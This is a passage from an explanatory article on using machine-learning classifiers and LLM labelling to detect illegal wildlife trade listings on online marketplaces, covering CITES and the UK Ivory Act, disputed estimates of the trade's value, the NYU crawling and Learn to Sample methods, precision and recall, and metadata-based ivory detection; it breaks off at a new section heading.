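# Using AI to detect illegal wildlife trade on online marketplaces, and where it fails

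## What illegal wildlife trade online is and who tries to detect it

Illegal wildlife trade is the buying and selling of wild animals, wild plants and things made from them in violation of an international treaty or the law of a country the goods pass through. *International Illegal Trade in Wildlife* (Wyler and Sheikh, 2008), a report for the US Congress, describes a trade that ranges from the barter of a single item in a village to shipments of several tons. Much of this trade has moved online over roughly the past fifteen years. Sellers post listings (advertisements or posts offering something for sale, with text, pictures, a price and seller data) on the same sites where other people sell furniture and used phones. Most listings on those sites are legal, including many of those for wildlife. There are far too many listings for people to read, so researchers, campaign groups and the sites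 themselves have turned to machine learning, which is software that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

### What sellers offer, and where

Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, sort the goods by how long they last and what buyers do with them. Luxury durables include ivory carvings, python-skin handbags, taxidermy and trophy heads. Goods for eating or medicine include pangolin scales, bear bile, powdered rhino horn and medicinal roots. Live or perishable goods include parrots, turtles, orchids, succulents and bushmeat. Their interest is in economics (a smuggler can store a tusk for years, but not an orchid), but the division also matters for detection software. A monkey is easy to recognize in a photograph, but a photograph may not show whether a carving is ivory or cow bone, or what a jar of powder contains.

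A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Biodiversity*, led by the conservation scientist Enrico Di Minin of the University of Helsinki, reports that thousands of species are traded illegally online. The review names Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, eBay, Google, Alibaba, Shopee and Tokopedia among the places where this happens, according to *Online Marketplaces Increasingly Endanger Biodiversity, Study Finds* (McLendon, 2026). Much of the trade takes place on ordinary shopping sites or in private areas of social media, and little of it depends on hidden parts of the internet. One earlier survey covered 280 platforms in six weeks and found 33,006 specimens from species that the main wildlife treaty covers. Of these, 54% were live animals and the rest were parts and products.

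*Social media fuels online wildlife trade* (Malinga, 2026), a press article about the review, credits it with finding more than 1,600 primates for sale in six weeks of mid-2025. The count appears to come instead from a May 2026 report by the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) and the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), which covers only the United States. According to IFAW's *US primate trade booming on social media, according to new research* (2026), the researchers searched Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and found 1,131 posts from 122 users, advertising 1,614 live animals. Over half were macaques, and prices ran from $250 to $6,500. Simple searches such as "monkey rehoming" turned up many of the posts.

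Eco-Business' *Illegal wildlife trade thrives on Facebook, report says* describes about 22,000 wild animals and animal parts that monitors found for sale online between April 2024 and March 2026, more than three-quarters of them on Facebook. Such counts depend on where monitors look and how easy each site is to search, so Facebook's share of the trade may differ from its share of what monitors find.

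### How large the trade is

News stories and campaign material often value the illegal wildlife trade at $7–23 billion a year. IFAW's announcement about primates uses the upper figure. *One way AI won't ruin the world* (Bohnett, 2026) gives the whole range and credits it to the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects.

The range is much older than that. It appears in the United Nations' 2014 report *The Environmental Crime Crisis*, in a table that lists timber and fish separately and carries a warning of "great uncertainties". The table cites three sources, dated 2008, 2011 and 2012. Two years later, in *The Rise of Environmental Crime*, Nellemann, Henriksen and colleagues (2016) repeated the range unchanged but said it needed revision. They gave the sources' actual estimates as $5–20 billion, $7.8–10 billion and $6–10 billion, none of which matches the range of $7–23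 billion.

The widest range, $5–20 billion, comes from Wyler and Sheikh. Their footnote cites a US government crime assessment from December 2000, a State Department announcement from 2005, and two web pages, one from a British police unit and one from Interpol. The $6–10 billion range also dates to US agencies in 2000. So a figure still used in 2026 rests largely on official guesses from around 2000, before Facebook existed. The upper figure, $23 billion, may have a worse problem, because *Illegal Wildlife Trafficking*, GIJN's guide for investigative journalists, traces it to a 2007 estimate of the *legal* trade by TRAFFIC, an organisation that monitors wildlife trade. The guide advises reporters to avoid the usual figures.

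Tow, Symes and Carrasco (2021), in *Economic value of illegal wildlife trade entering the USA*, tried to produce a better estimate with a method that others could repeat. They took the 3,912 seizures that US authorities recorded in 2013, looked up a price for each kind of product from each species, and multiplied price by quantity. Then they divided by the share of cargo that officers inspect, to allow for what got through. They estimated the trade at $4.3 billion a year for the United States alone (uncertainty range $1.3–9.6 billion), or $3.2 billion ($0.6–8.2 billion) without the prices that came from news reports or looked like outliers.

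Tow and colleagues conclude that the global estimates are probably too low, and Midgette and Gore interpret the result the same way. That could be right, but the result depends heavily on the inspection rate of about 5%, which comes from research on rhino horn, ivory and drug couriers. Dividing the value of the seized goods by 5% multiplies it by twenty. If officers had inspected 10%, the $4.3 billion would fall to about $2.2 billion. Midgette and Gore say that no reliable estimate of the global total currently exists, and the history of the $7–23 billion range gives no reason to disagree.

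Eco-Business reports a value of $65 million for the sales in its two-year count, less than a hundredth of even the low estimate. The gap is weak evidence against either number, because the monitors saw only public advertisements, and not all of those. For someone building a detector, the value of the trade matters less than how many of the listings on a given site are illegal, which depends first on what the law forbids.

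### The treaty and national law

The main international rules come from CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, in force since 1975. It had 185 parties in 2026 and covered 6,610 animal species and 34,310 plant species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). The treaty sorts these species into three appendices.

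- **Appendix I** holds species threatened with extinction, about 1,100 of them. Rhinoceroses, sea turtles and tigers are the examples in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES 101* (2024). CITES bars nearly all international trade in them for commercial purposes.
- **Appendix II** holds most of the rest, including lions, American ginseng and many corals. These species may not be in danger yet but could be if trade ran unchecked. Trade is legal with a permit, and a country may grant an export permit only after its scientific authority has found that the export will not harm the survival of the species, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *CITES CoP20* explains.
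- **Appendix III** holds some 300 species that a single country protects at home and for which it has asked other countries to help control trade.

Trade in the great majority of CITES-listed species requires paperwork but is not banned, though TRAFFIC notes that people commonly mistake listing for a ban. The lists also change, so a detector with a fixed list of protected species goes out of date. Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* reports that the parties added 77 species at their meeting in Samarkand in late 2025.

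CITES governs trade across borders, but an online listing appears before anything has crossed one. An advertisement for an Appendix I animal breaks the treaty's rules only if the sale leads to an export or import. National law determines whether the seller may offer the animal to a buyer within the same country. These laws vary a great deal, and whether the offer is legal may depend on facts such as whether the animal was born in captivity.

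The United Kingdom's Ivory Act 2018 shows how far a country can go beyond the treaty. It came into force on 6 June 2022 and forbids almost all buying and selling of ivory, including sales between two people in the same street. Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning*, list its five exemptions:

1. items from before 1947 that contain only a little ivory;
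2. musical instruments from before 1975 that contain ivory;
3. portrait miniatures from before 1918;
4. purchases by qualifying museums;
5. items from before 1918 of outstanding artistic importance.

Four of the five exemptions depend on the object's age, and the other depends on who is buying. A photograph can show that a piano has ivory keys, but not whether the maker finished it in 1974 or 1976, and a seller passing off a newer piece has a reason to misstate the date. Even a perfect ivory detector therefore couldn't determine whether some of the items it found were legal to sell.

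### Platform policy is a separate set of rules

Marketplaces also set their own rules. eBay announced a worldwide ban on ivory in 2008, and it took effect in 2009. The ban covers elephant, hippopotamus, walrus and narwhal ivory. Sellers may still offer bone from animals that do not produce ivory, provided they name the species. Tamosiunas and colleagues point out that people exploit this exception by listing ivory as "cow bone" or "bovine bone" and relying on the photographs to show buyers what it is.

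eBay's ivory ban differs from the Ivory Act in most ways that matter for detection. It applies even in countries where selling ivory is legal, and it has no exception for antique miniatures. eBay can also enforce it by removing a listing, without proving an offence in court. Breaking one rule therefore doesn't prove that a seller has broken the other. For example, a private seller in Britain could offer an ordinary buyer a genuine portrait miniature from 1900 and a newly carved elephant-ivory figure, first on eBay and then on a classified-ads site with no rule about ivory. Those four listings would cover every combination of breaking and complying with the ban and the Act.

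| | eBay (bans ivory) | Site with no ivory rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Miniature from 1900** | Legal, but banned by the platform | Legal and allowed |
| **Newly carved figure** | Illegal and banned by the platform | Illegal, but allowed by the platform |

(Many sites forbid unlawful goods in their general terms. "Allowed" here means that no specific rule tells a moderator to remove the item.)

Much of the wildlife that researchers find for sale belongs in the legal and allowed cell. Mongabay's *Endangered shark trophies dominate the online wildlife trade, study finds* (2025) covers a search of 148 marketplaces that found 546 products from 83 species. Spencer Roberts, one of the researchers, called this trade primarily legal and pointed out that legal trade can endanger a species too. That is a good reason to study it, but a tool that flags all trade in threatened species will mostly flag people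 who have broken no law.

It is harder to tell whether the primate posts were illegal. They fairly clearly broke platform policy, because the platforms in that study restrict sales of live wildlife and sellers got round the restriction by presenting sales as adoptions or rescues. WWF's Crawford Allan described such purchases as often the last link in a criminal chain, and some surely are. But IFAW also calls American legislation on primates inconsistent or weak and asks Congress to pass a new federal law, the Captive Primate Safety Act, which suggests that a fair number of the 1,614 animals offered for sale were being sold lawfully. That total therefore shouldn't be read as a count of crimes.

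### Who looks, and what they need

At first, almost nobody tried to detect illegal wildlife trade online. *Monitoring online illegal wildlife trade* (2024), from the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), divides the history into a rise in online trading, a period of self-regulation by platforms, and a period in which governments began to regulate them. Several kinds of people now search for illegal wildlife listings, and they want different things from their software.

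Platforms have the most complete data, since they hold every listing on their own site along with information about the seller. They enforce their own policy, so they don't need to determine whether an item such as an ivory miniature is legal to sell. They need to judge each new listing quickly and at low cost, with few enough mistakes that lawful sellers don't leave.

Campaign groups such as WWF and IFAW mostly work from outside the marketplaces. They report listings and press companies to adopt the same wildlife rules and better automated detection, partly through the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online, a partnership with technology companies. A detection tool is useful to them if it finds plenty of clear cases, since missing some does little harm to a campaign.

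A detection tool that overlooks a whole class of listings can do a lot of harm to research. Someone who wants to know which species are on sale, or whether trade is growing, needs a count with known errors, and such a tool will distort the count without any sign that it has. NYU's *How AI Is Tracking Illegal Wildlife Trade Hidden in Online Marketplaces* describes a system that has gathered more than 11 million wildlife advertisements. Speed matters less to researchers. For example, the search behind the shark-trophy findings ran from March to June 2018, and the news coverage dates from 2025.

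Police need an offence, a suspect and evidence that will stand up in court, and they can follow up very few leads. Bohnett reports that an Interpol operation across 134 countries in late 2025 identified about 1,100 suspects. That is a tiny number compared with the listings online. A short list of strong cases is more useful to police than a long list of possible ones. Some monitoring projects try to serve both police and governments. GI-TOC (2026), for example, is building a network of national data hubs whose findings go to law enforcement and policymakers.

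Annette Hübschle, a social scientist at the University of Cape Town and a co-author of the *Nature Reviews Biodiversity* review, thinks this list of searchers leaves out local communities and conservation workers. In Malinga's account, she argues that they are often the first to notice a new smuggling route or a new code word (an innocent-looking term that buyers understand but filters don't flag). The review treats AI-assisted monitoring as one of five approaches, alongside platform rules with independent audits, coordination between the groups involved, campaigns to reduce demand, and international policy.

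### Measuring a detector

Most of the tools are classifiers, which are models that assign a listing or an image to a category, usually with a score for how well it fits. A few standard measures describe how well a classifier works, and one invented example can illustrate them all.

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 eBay listings for carved objects from sellers in Britain, and 20 of the listings are for ivory. The classifier flags 25 listings, 15 of which are for ivory.

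The *base rate* is the share of all screened listings that belong to the target category: 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The ten flagged listings that turn out to be bone or plastic are *false positives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged listings that really belong to the target, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of target listings that the tool flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

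F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either of them is low. A tool can't get a good score by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by flagging only one certain case, which gives very low recall.

Accuracy, the share of all listings that the tool sorts correctly, is nearly useless here. This classifier gets 985 of the 1,000 right (98.5%), but a program that never flags anything would find no ivory and still get 980 right (98%).

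All of this depends on everyone agreeing about what to detect. Suppose eight of the 20 ivory objects are exempt under the Ivory Act, and six of those eight are among the flagged listings. A moderator at eBay and a police officer then look at the same 25 alerts.

| | eBay moderator: any ivory | Police officer: illegal ivory |
|---|---|---|
| Listings in the target | 20 | 12 |
| Base rate | 2% | 1.2% |
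| Correct flags | 15 | 9 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 |
| Missed | 5 | 3 |
| Precision | 60% | 36% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Both columns describe the same software. Most alerts are correct for the moderator's purposes, but the officer spends nearly two-thirds of the time on listings that break no law. A published precision figure therefore means little without knowing whether the people who labelled the test data were marking any ivory, only ivory that breaks the site's rules, or only ivory that breaks the law.

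The 2% in the example is also high. *Online wildlife trade in species of conservation concern*, a study of 156 Philippine species across five digital platforms, found about 5,000 highly relevant instances of trade in 1.47 million posts, or between three and four per thousand. Precision tends to fall as the target gets rarer, even when the classifier is no worse. The researchers used automated filters to help find these instances, but still found it essential to check the results by hand.

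## Collecting listings and labelling examples to train on

A classifier needs listings to sort and labelled examples to learn from. Juliana Freire, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), leads a project that has built tools for getting both. The 11 million advertisements mentioned above came from this project. Her group works outside the marketplaces, so it sees only what any visitor can see.

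### From a search term to a row of data

In *A Flexible and Scalable Approach for Collecting Wildlife Advertisements on the Web*, Barbosa, Chakraborty and Freire (2024) compiled 1,017 search terms from the scientific and English names of the animals in CITES Appendix I. To choose the sites, they ran web searches for products such as "tiger taxidermy" and noted which shops appeared repeatedly. They chose 49 sites, 20 of which were national versions of eBay. The address of a search-results page usually contains the search term, so a program can write the address for "pangolin" on eBay without using the search box. Combining every term with every site gives 1,017 × 49 = 49,833 addresses, or *seeds*, from which the software starts.

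A crawler (a program that downloads web pages and follows their links) then visits each seed. The group's crawler is "scoped", meaning that it follows a link only if the link leads to one of the chosen sites. It can still pick up pages that no search returned, such as the items a shop recommends next to a product. It also spaces out its requests so as not to overload anyone's server. Barbosa and colleagues started it on 8 August 2023, and it had fetched over 11 million pages by 5 September. (They count this as 34 days, though the dates are 28 days apart.)

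Most of a downloaded page is clutter, such as menus, sponsored items and other sellers' goods, and each site arranges it differently. Barbosa and colleagues ran three tools on 954,684 of the pages. One extracts the title and text. Another learns where a site puts the price or the seller's name after a person shows it a few examples. The third reads the hidden product data that some shops embed for search engines. How much the tools recovered varied a lot by field.

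| Field | Records that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 946,732 | 99% |
| Description | 805,449 | 84% |
| Image address | 787,185 | 82% |
| Price | 682,652 | 72% |
| Location | 25,150 | 2.6% |
| Seller's name | 8,910 | 0.9% |

The last row shows a serious gap. More than 99% of these records lack the seller's name, which is needed to tell whether forty listings come from forty people or one dealer. Barbosa and colleagues call their extraction tools brittle because a tool that used to find the price may find nothing after a shop redesigns its pages.

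The final step is to filter the search results, because most of them aren't wildlife. A search for "Brazilian blue parrot", for example, returned a postcard, a parrot carved from crystal and a stuffed parrot. The researchers used a *zero-shot* classifier, one that hasn't been trained on examples of the task. It was a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model much smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots. The model received the product's name and the incomplete sentence "This product advertisement is about …", and it scored seven possible endings: a real animal, an animal body part, a faux animal, a faux body part, a toy, a print of an animal, or an object.

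The classifier labelled 1,080 records as real animals and 49,211 as animal body parts, a combined 50,291 records, or 5.3% of the total. These labels are guesses based only on the product name, and Barbosa and colleagues say the classifier isn't foolproof. A seller who writes "python bag" may mean the skin or the pattern. The true number of relevant listings could be well above or below 50,000.

The dataset has almost a million listings from 41 marketplaces, covering 235 species and 20 languages. Only a small fraction are for wildlife, and about one in 900 of all listings is for a live animal.

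### What the 11 million are

The 11 million advertisements that NYU announced in March 2026 probably come from the same crawl as the 2024 dataset, though that dataset is less than a tenth the size. NYU Tandon's *Tracking Wildlife Trafficking in the Age of Online Marketplaces* gives the collection time as 34 days, which matches the figures for 2023, when the 11 million were web pages of every kind. If the relevant share of all those pages were also 5.3%, they would include about 580,000 wildlife listings. Fetching was faster than the rest of the pipeline, which could handle 145,000 pages a day and would take about eleven weeks to process 11 million.

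Smaller, cleaner collections have been more informative. NYU Tandon describes an analysis of 14,000 eBay listings for reptile leather, 72% of which were for about ten combinations of animal and product, such as crocodile bags and alligator watches. In a similar set of shark and ray trophies, tiger sharks made up a fifth, and over 85% of the listings came from sellers in the United States. NYU Tandon's caption calls these "illegal trophies", which goes further than the evidence, because Spencer Roberts, who worked on the group's earlier shark study, called that trade primarily legal.

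### Why good examples are scarce

Making a clean set of leather or shark listings requires a filter for that product, and a filter better than the zero-shot one needs labelled examples, which are scarce. *Prevalence of endangered shark trophies in automated detection* (Chakraborty, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2018 search of 148 marketplaces. Over fifteen weeks, the search tool looked for nearly 14,000 species and found 10,699 listings, of which only 4,131 contained a full species name. After a keyword filter and a check by hand, 546 were left. Shark trophies made up 61% of these, leaving only about 210 verified listings for everything else.

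How much more labelling helps depends heavily on which listings are chosen. If the zero-shot counts are roughly right, a random sample of 1,000 listings from the 2024 dataset would contain, on average, about 53 relevant listings and one live animal, and about a third of such samples would contain no live animals. Collecting 500 examples of live animals this way would mean labelling some 440,000 listings. A classifier trained on the first 1,000 would have about 947 irrelevant examples. It could get most of them right by labelling everything irrelevant, and it would have very few examples from which to learn how wildlife products differ from each other.

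Searching by keyword yields more relevant listings but can bias the training data. The NYU VIDA Center notes on its project website, *Advancing Wildlife Conservation*, that a search for "shark" on eBay returns toys, shirts and vacuum cleaners (Shark is a brand). "Shark jaw" does better, though it also returns fossils. A classifier trained only on listings that match "shark jaw" will learn to tell a fresh jaw from a fossil one, but it will have no examples of dried fins, mounted tails or titles in Indonesian. If the relevant examples come from the keyword search and the irrelevant ones from everywhere else, the word "jaw" separates the two groups almost perfectly, and the classifier may learn little more than that keyword.

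### Learn to Sample

Learn to Sample (LTS), a method Freire's group published in 2025, is designed to avoid both problems. It has an LLM label a small number of listings, chosen a batch at a time, and uses those labels to train a much smaller classifier that sorts the rest. Its way of choosing the batches is new.

First the software sorts all the unlabelled listings into clusters of similar text, so that toys mostly end up with toys and leather bags with leather bags. The only way to find out which clusters matter is to try them, and each try costs money. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler may miss a better machine by always playing the best one so far, but would waste most of the money by playing them all equally.

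LTS uses a standard solution, Thompson sampling. For each cluster, it counts wins (rounds in which labels from that cluster improved the classifier) and losses (rounds in which they didn't). In the usual version, a cluster with *w* wins and *l* losses gets the probability distribution Beta(*w* + 1, *l* + 1), which describes how high its real success rate is likely to be. This distribution has an average of (*w* + 1) / (*w* + *l* + 2) and narrows as the cluster is tried more often. At the start of each round, the software draws one random number from each cluster's distribution and selects the cluster with the highest draw.

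This example of one round uses invented numbers. A search for "shark" has produced 10,000 listings in three clusters (a real run would have more), and six rounds are complete.

| Cluster | Mostly contains | Wins | Losses | Average | This round's draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Toys and shirts | 0 | 2 | 25% | 0.31 |
| B | Fossils and jewellery | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| C | Jaws and mounted heads | 2 | 0 | 75% | 0.66 |

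C has the best record, and with these counts it would get the highest draw about 78% of the time, compared with 19% for B and 3% for A. In this round, B got the highest draw.

1. The software takes 100 listings from cluster B and sends them to the LLM with a description of what counts as a shark product.
2. The LLM labels 12 as relevant (necklaces with real teeth, say) and 88 as irrelevant.
3. The software adds all 100 to the training set and retrains the small classifier.
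4. It tests the classifier on labelled listings that it keeps apart from the training set. The F1 score has risen from 0.70 to 0.74.
5. That counts as a reward, so B now has two wins and one loss, and its average rises from 50% to 60%. If the score had fallen, B would have one win and two losses and an average of 40%.

Over many rounds, most of the labelling budget goes to clusters whose listings still improve the model. The reward is noisy, though. If the test set holds only 50 relevant listings, finding two more of them raises recall by four percentage points, which can happen by luck. The method also tends to miss listings where sellers disguise their goods. A listing worded like one for a toy will land in cluster A, and after a few rounds without a reward, the software will rarely sample from that cluster again.

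### How well it worked

The group tested LTS on three tasks, including finding reptile leather goods and shark and ray trophies. The best classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.95. The project's website calls this "95% accuracy", which understates the result because high accuracy is easy to reach when the target is rare.

For leather, the group's write-up mistakenly gives an F1 score of 0.940 for the classifier that uses only words. According to the results tables, that classifier scored 0.855, and the version that uses both words and pictures scored 0.940. This matters to anyone planning to copy the method because, if precision and recall are about equal, the words-only classifier misses 145 of every 1,000 relevant listings, while the combined version misses 60. Pictures didn't help on every task, and they make the system slower and more expensive to run. They plausibly help most when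 the title is ambiguous, as with "python bag", and least when the title is already clear.

The group also reports that its small classifiers did better than LLMs that labelled the listings directly. This sounds odd, because an LLM had supplied the training labels. It can happen when the LLM's mistakes are scattered. If it calls one crocodile wallet fake and labels thirty similar ones correctly, a classifier trained on all of them will tend to follow the majority. Training gives no such protection against consistent mistakes. If the LLM never recognises a particular code word, the classifier will learn to ignore it too. (These scores also depend on how common the target was in the test data, a point that belongs with testing.)

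### What labelling costs now

LTS was designed partly to reduce the cost of labelling. The group spent about $40 on labels for a task. It estimated that having GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, label every listing would cost between $320 and $14,000, depending on the size of the collection. The project's website gives different figures, $60 for LTS and $17,000 for GPT-4.

Those prices are out of date. AI companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word, and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text it receives. OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists the old GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The website mentions more than 700,000 listings. If the $14,000 was for a collection of that size, each listing cost two cents, which at those rates covers about 650 tokens of listing and instructions and a 10-token answer. The table applies the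 same token counts to OpenAI's autumn 2026 prices for its GPT-6 models, of which Astra is the most expensive and Luna the cheapest.

| Model | Price in / out per million tokens | 700,000 listings | 11 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | $14,070 | $221,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $4,900 | $77,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $980 | $15,400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $49 | $770 |

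Customers who can wait for their results pay half, which brings Luna down to about $25 for the 700,000 listings. Much of the drop in price is very recent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of the previous Luna by roughly 80%. Before that cut, the same job would have cost about $500. Other companies' models may cost more. At the rate Google Cloud lists for Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026, sending in the listings would cost about $340, not including the charge for the model's output.

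These figures are rough. They would be higher if the listings included photographs or if the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, since companies charge for that reasoning as output. Still, a cheap model can now label an entire collection for about what the group paid to label a small sample, so labelling everything is no longer too expensive at this scale.

A small classifier is also worth training because it runs on the owner's computer, keeps sellers' data in-house, and gives the same answer next year, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model. A low price doesn't make a model accurate, so someone still has to check Luna's labels against listings that experts have examined, which are as scarce as before. *HILTS* (Barbosa, Ramos and colleagues, 2025), the group's follow-up to LTS, has people and LLMs label data together. That seems the right direction, because the shortage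 now is of labels that somebody has verified.

### What a crawl can't reach

All of this applies only to pages a program can open. Gray and Haysom (2026), in *Wildlife has a Facebook problem*, analyse the two-year count described earlier, in which human monitors in ten countries found about 22,000 advertisements. They report that 74% of the advertisements were on Facebook, and 76% of those were in groups. Facebook groups alone held 57% of everything the monitors found. Some of those groups are private, and a crawler that starts from searches on shopping sites won't enter even the public ones.

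Searching is also a poor way to find such listings. Monitors came across 78% of the Facebook listings without looking for them, either inside groups or because Facebook's recommendation system put them in the monitor's feed. That figure is partly an effect of the method, since an account that joins wildlife groups will see more wildlife. But buyers also find listings this way, and an anonymous crawler has no feed. Language is another obstacle, since only 12% of the listings were in English. The monitors search with local names, misspellings and known code words, whereas the NYU seeds were scientific and English names.

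An advertisement that a crawler finds may be only the first step of a sale. Gray and Haysom describe sellers who advertise in public, agree the deal in private messages and take payment by bank transfer. About 60% of the advertisements gave an asking price, but outsiders usually can't see whether a sale followed, who the buyer was or what they paid.

The ten countries don't include the United States or any country in Europe, so the count leaves out eBay's main markets. The monitors also dropped any platform where an initial look found nothing. Even so, the two methods are clearly sampling different trades. Of the Facebook listings, 84% involved Appendix I species, including pangolins and slow lorises. The NYU group's best-studied collections are handbags, watches and shark jaws. A classifier trained on those will have seen few of the listings that matter most to police.

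Data from ordinary shopping sites also has gaps. The NYU group prepared searches for 49 sites, but its dataset covers 41. A site may be missing because it blocks crawlers, has changed the format of its search URLs, or had no matching listings.

### Privacy and the law

Outside groups could once scan Facebook automatically through its API, which lets other companies' software request data. Facebook restricted the API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained personal data on up to 87 million users. Gray and Haysom argue that this predictably left researchers and police unable to run broad scans of groups and pages. Most detection now depends on people searching by hand or on Facebook's parent company, Meta, checking its own site. The restriction protects the privacy of both ordinary users and wildlife dealers, and an open API probably could not help detect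 dealers without putting ordinary users' privacy at risk. Limiting access to approved researchers would be a compromise.

Scraping (copying data from web pages with a program) without permission is legally uncertain. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a US federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the federal law against hacking. The trial court later found that hiQ had still broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Researchers who log in to a site have usually accepted such an agreement, which is another reason public shop pages are easier to study than social media.

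European data protection law covers personal information, such as a seller's name, phone number and town, even when the seller has published it. Researchers need a legal basis to collect this data and shouldn't keep more than the work requires. Putting a label such as "probably illegal" next to someone's name makes the record more sensitive, because the law puts extra limits on data about criminal offences, though it is debatable whether those limits apply to a model's prediction. For a study of which products are on sale, it may be safer not to store names at all, but a study of criminal networks can't avoid storing them.

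The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses the access problem by requiring the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data for studying risks within the EU, including the spread of illegal content. Smaller marketplaces are exempt, and all ten countries in Gray and Haysom's count are outside the EU.

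## Sorting listings by their text and seller data

A crawl produces rows of text and numbers, most of them irrelevant. Sorting them by what the seller typed and by data such as the price, the number of bids and the seller's reviews takes the least computing power. Two invented eBay listings show how the main methods do this when the target is anything made of ivory.

- **The figure:** "Antique carved ivory figure of a fisherman, Japanese. Small crack to base." £180, postage £6.50, seven bids.
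- **The mirror:** "Antique carved oak mirror, ivory finish. Small crack to frame." £180, postage £12, two bids.

### Keyword rules

A rule that looks for the word "ivory" flags both a listing for a carved ivory figure and one for a carved mirror with an ivory finish. Also requiring the word "carved" doesn't separate them. Excluding listings with the word "finish" removes the mirror, but it also removes any ivory figure whose seller praises its smooth finish.

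The word "ivory" has too many ordinary uses to be a reliable sign of a wildlife sale on its own. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Wildlife Product Trading in Online Social Networks*, found it in tweets that advertised a silk bedspread, thanked followers from Ivory Coast and argued about a bill on ivory documents. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Machine Learning to Detect Wildlife Product Promotion and Sales*, also found it in museum captions and a news item about cocoa prices.

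How often the keyword rule is wrong depends on the mix of posts it is applied to. In a test set that Mou and colleagues built with ten ordinary posts for every sale post, 46% of the posts containing "ivory" offered it for sale. Xu and colleagues collected 133,584 tweets containing "ivory" or one of three code words, without setting the ratio of sale posts to ordinary ones, and found 53 that promoted ivory, or about one in 2,500.

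Keyword rules are still the first step in most projects, because a site's search box accepts only words. GI-TOC's *Combating the illegal wildlife trade online* (2026), a handbook for investigators, recommends a short list for each species that combines its names with product words ("horn", "scales") and sales terms ("available", "delivery"). Investigators then revise the list after each round of searching. Even a good list is more likely to find sellers who advertise openly. Davies, Hinsley and colleagues warn in *Identifying opportunities for expert‐mediated triangulation in monitoring wildlife trade on social media* that text searches can miss a growing amount of relevant material, particularly outside social media groups.

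A classifier applied after a keyword search can only detect listings that the search returned. If a study collects its listings by searching for "ivory" and reports a recall of 82%, its tool found 82% of the ivory listings that use that word.

### Prices, bids and sellers

The 82% figure comes from *Automatic detection of potentially illegal online sales of elephant ivory* (Hernandez-Castro and Roberts, 2015), which tested how well software could flag such sales without reading the description. Every Friday for eight weeks in spring 2014, the researchers downloaded the listings in eBay UK's Antiques section that matched "ivory", 1,159 in total. eBay had banned ivory sales five years earlier. Two former law enforcement officers examined the text and photographs and marked 214 listings as potentially illegal elephant ivory. The software received only *metadata*, which consisted of 37 other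 facts about each listing, such as the price, postage cost, number of bids and seller's reviews.

The software used CN2, an algorithm that learns if-then rules from labelled examples. It first predicted whether an item was elephant ivory, and was right about 88% of the time. It then used that prediction to help classify the item as potentially illegal or not. Using two steps raised the overall accuracy from 87% to 93%.

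The number of bids was one of the most useful facts, which surprised the researchers. They explain that bidders had looked at the photographs and recognised valuable material, so the software was indirectly using the bidders' judgement. A rule such as "more than five bids and postage above £4" would flag the figure but not the mirror. However, neither listing would have any bids an hour after the seller posted it, and a fixed-price listing never gets any. The method is therefore better suited to studying past sales than to stopping new ones.

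The published scores make the tool look better than it was. Its F1 score of 0.96 is for recognising *lawful* listings. For the suspect ones, the paper's own counts give a different picture:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potentially illegal** | 176 | 38 | 214 |
| **Other** | 44 | 901 | 945 |

That is a recall of 82%, a precision of 80% and an F1 score of 0.81. The accuracy was 93%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 81.5%. The 93% may also be too high, because Hernandez-Castro and Roberts don't make clear whether the first step had already trained on the listings it then made predictions about.

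Still, 0.81 is a good score for a tool that ignored the text and pictures. The researchers argue that metadata is also hard for sellers to manipulate because the platform generates much of it. That is true of bids and reviews but not of price or postage.

A seller's history is of limited help because most sellers have very few listings. In *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces*, the paper that introduced Learn to Sample, Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025) found 15,606 eBay listings for animal leather from 8,347 sellers. The top 100 sellers accounted for 3,086 of them, about 31 each, while the rest averaged one and a half. About two-thirds of the top 100 specialised in particular products, such as watch straps or boots, and the others sold exotic leather alongside assorted luxury or vintage goods.

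Seller data can make a classifier worse. When Mou and colleagues added users' profile descriptions to a model that already used text and images, its precision fell from 82% to 69% and its recall from 93% to 73%. The sales posts in the data came from only 85 users, and the model had probably memorised those users instead of learning what sellers have in common.

Metadata now makes more sense alongside text than in place of it. A platform can use it to link many listings to one dealer, but outside researchers often can't because their crawls rarely capture the seller's name.

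### Counting words

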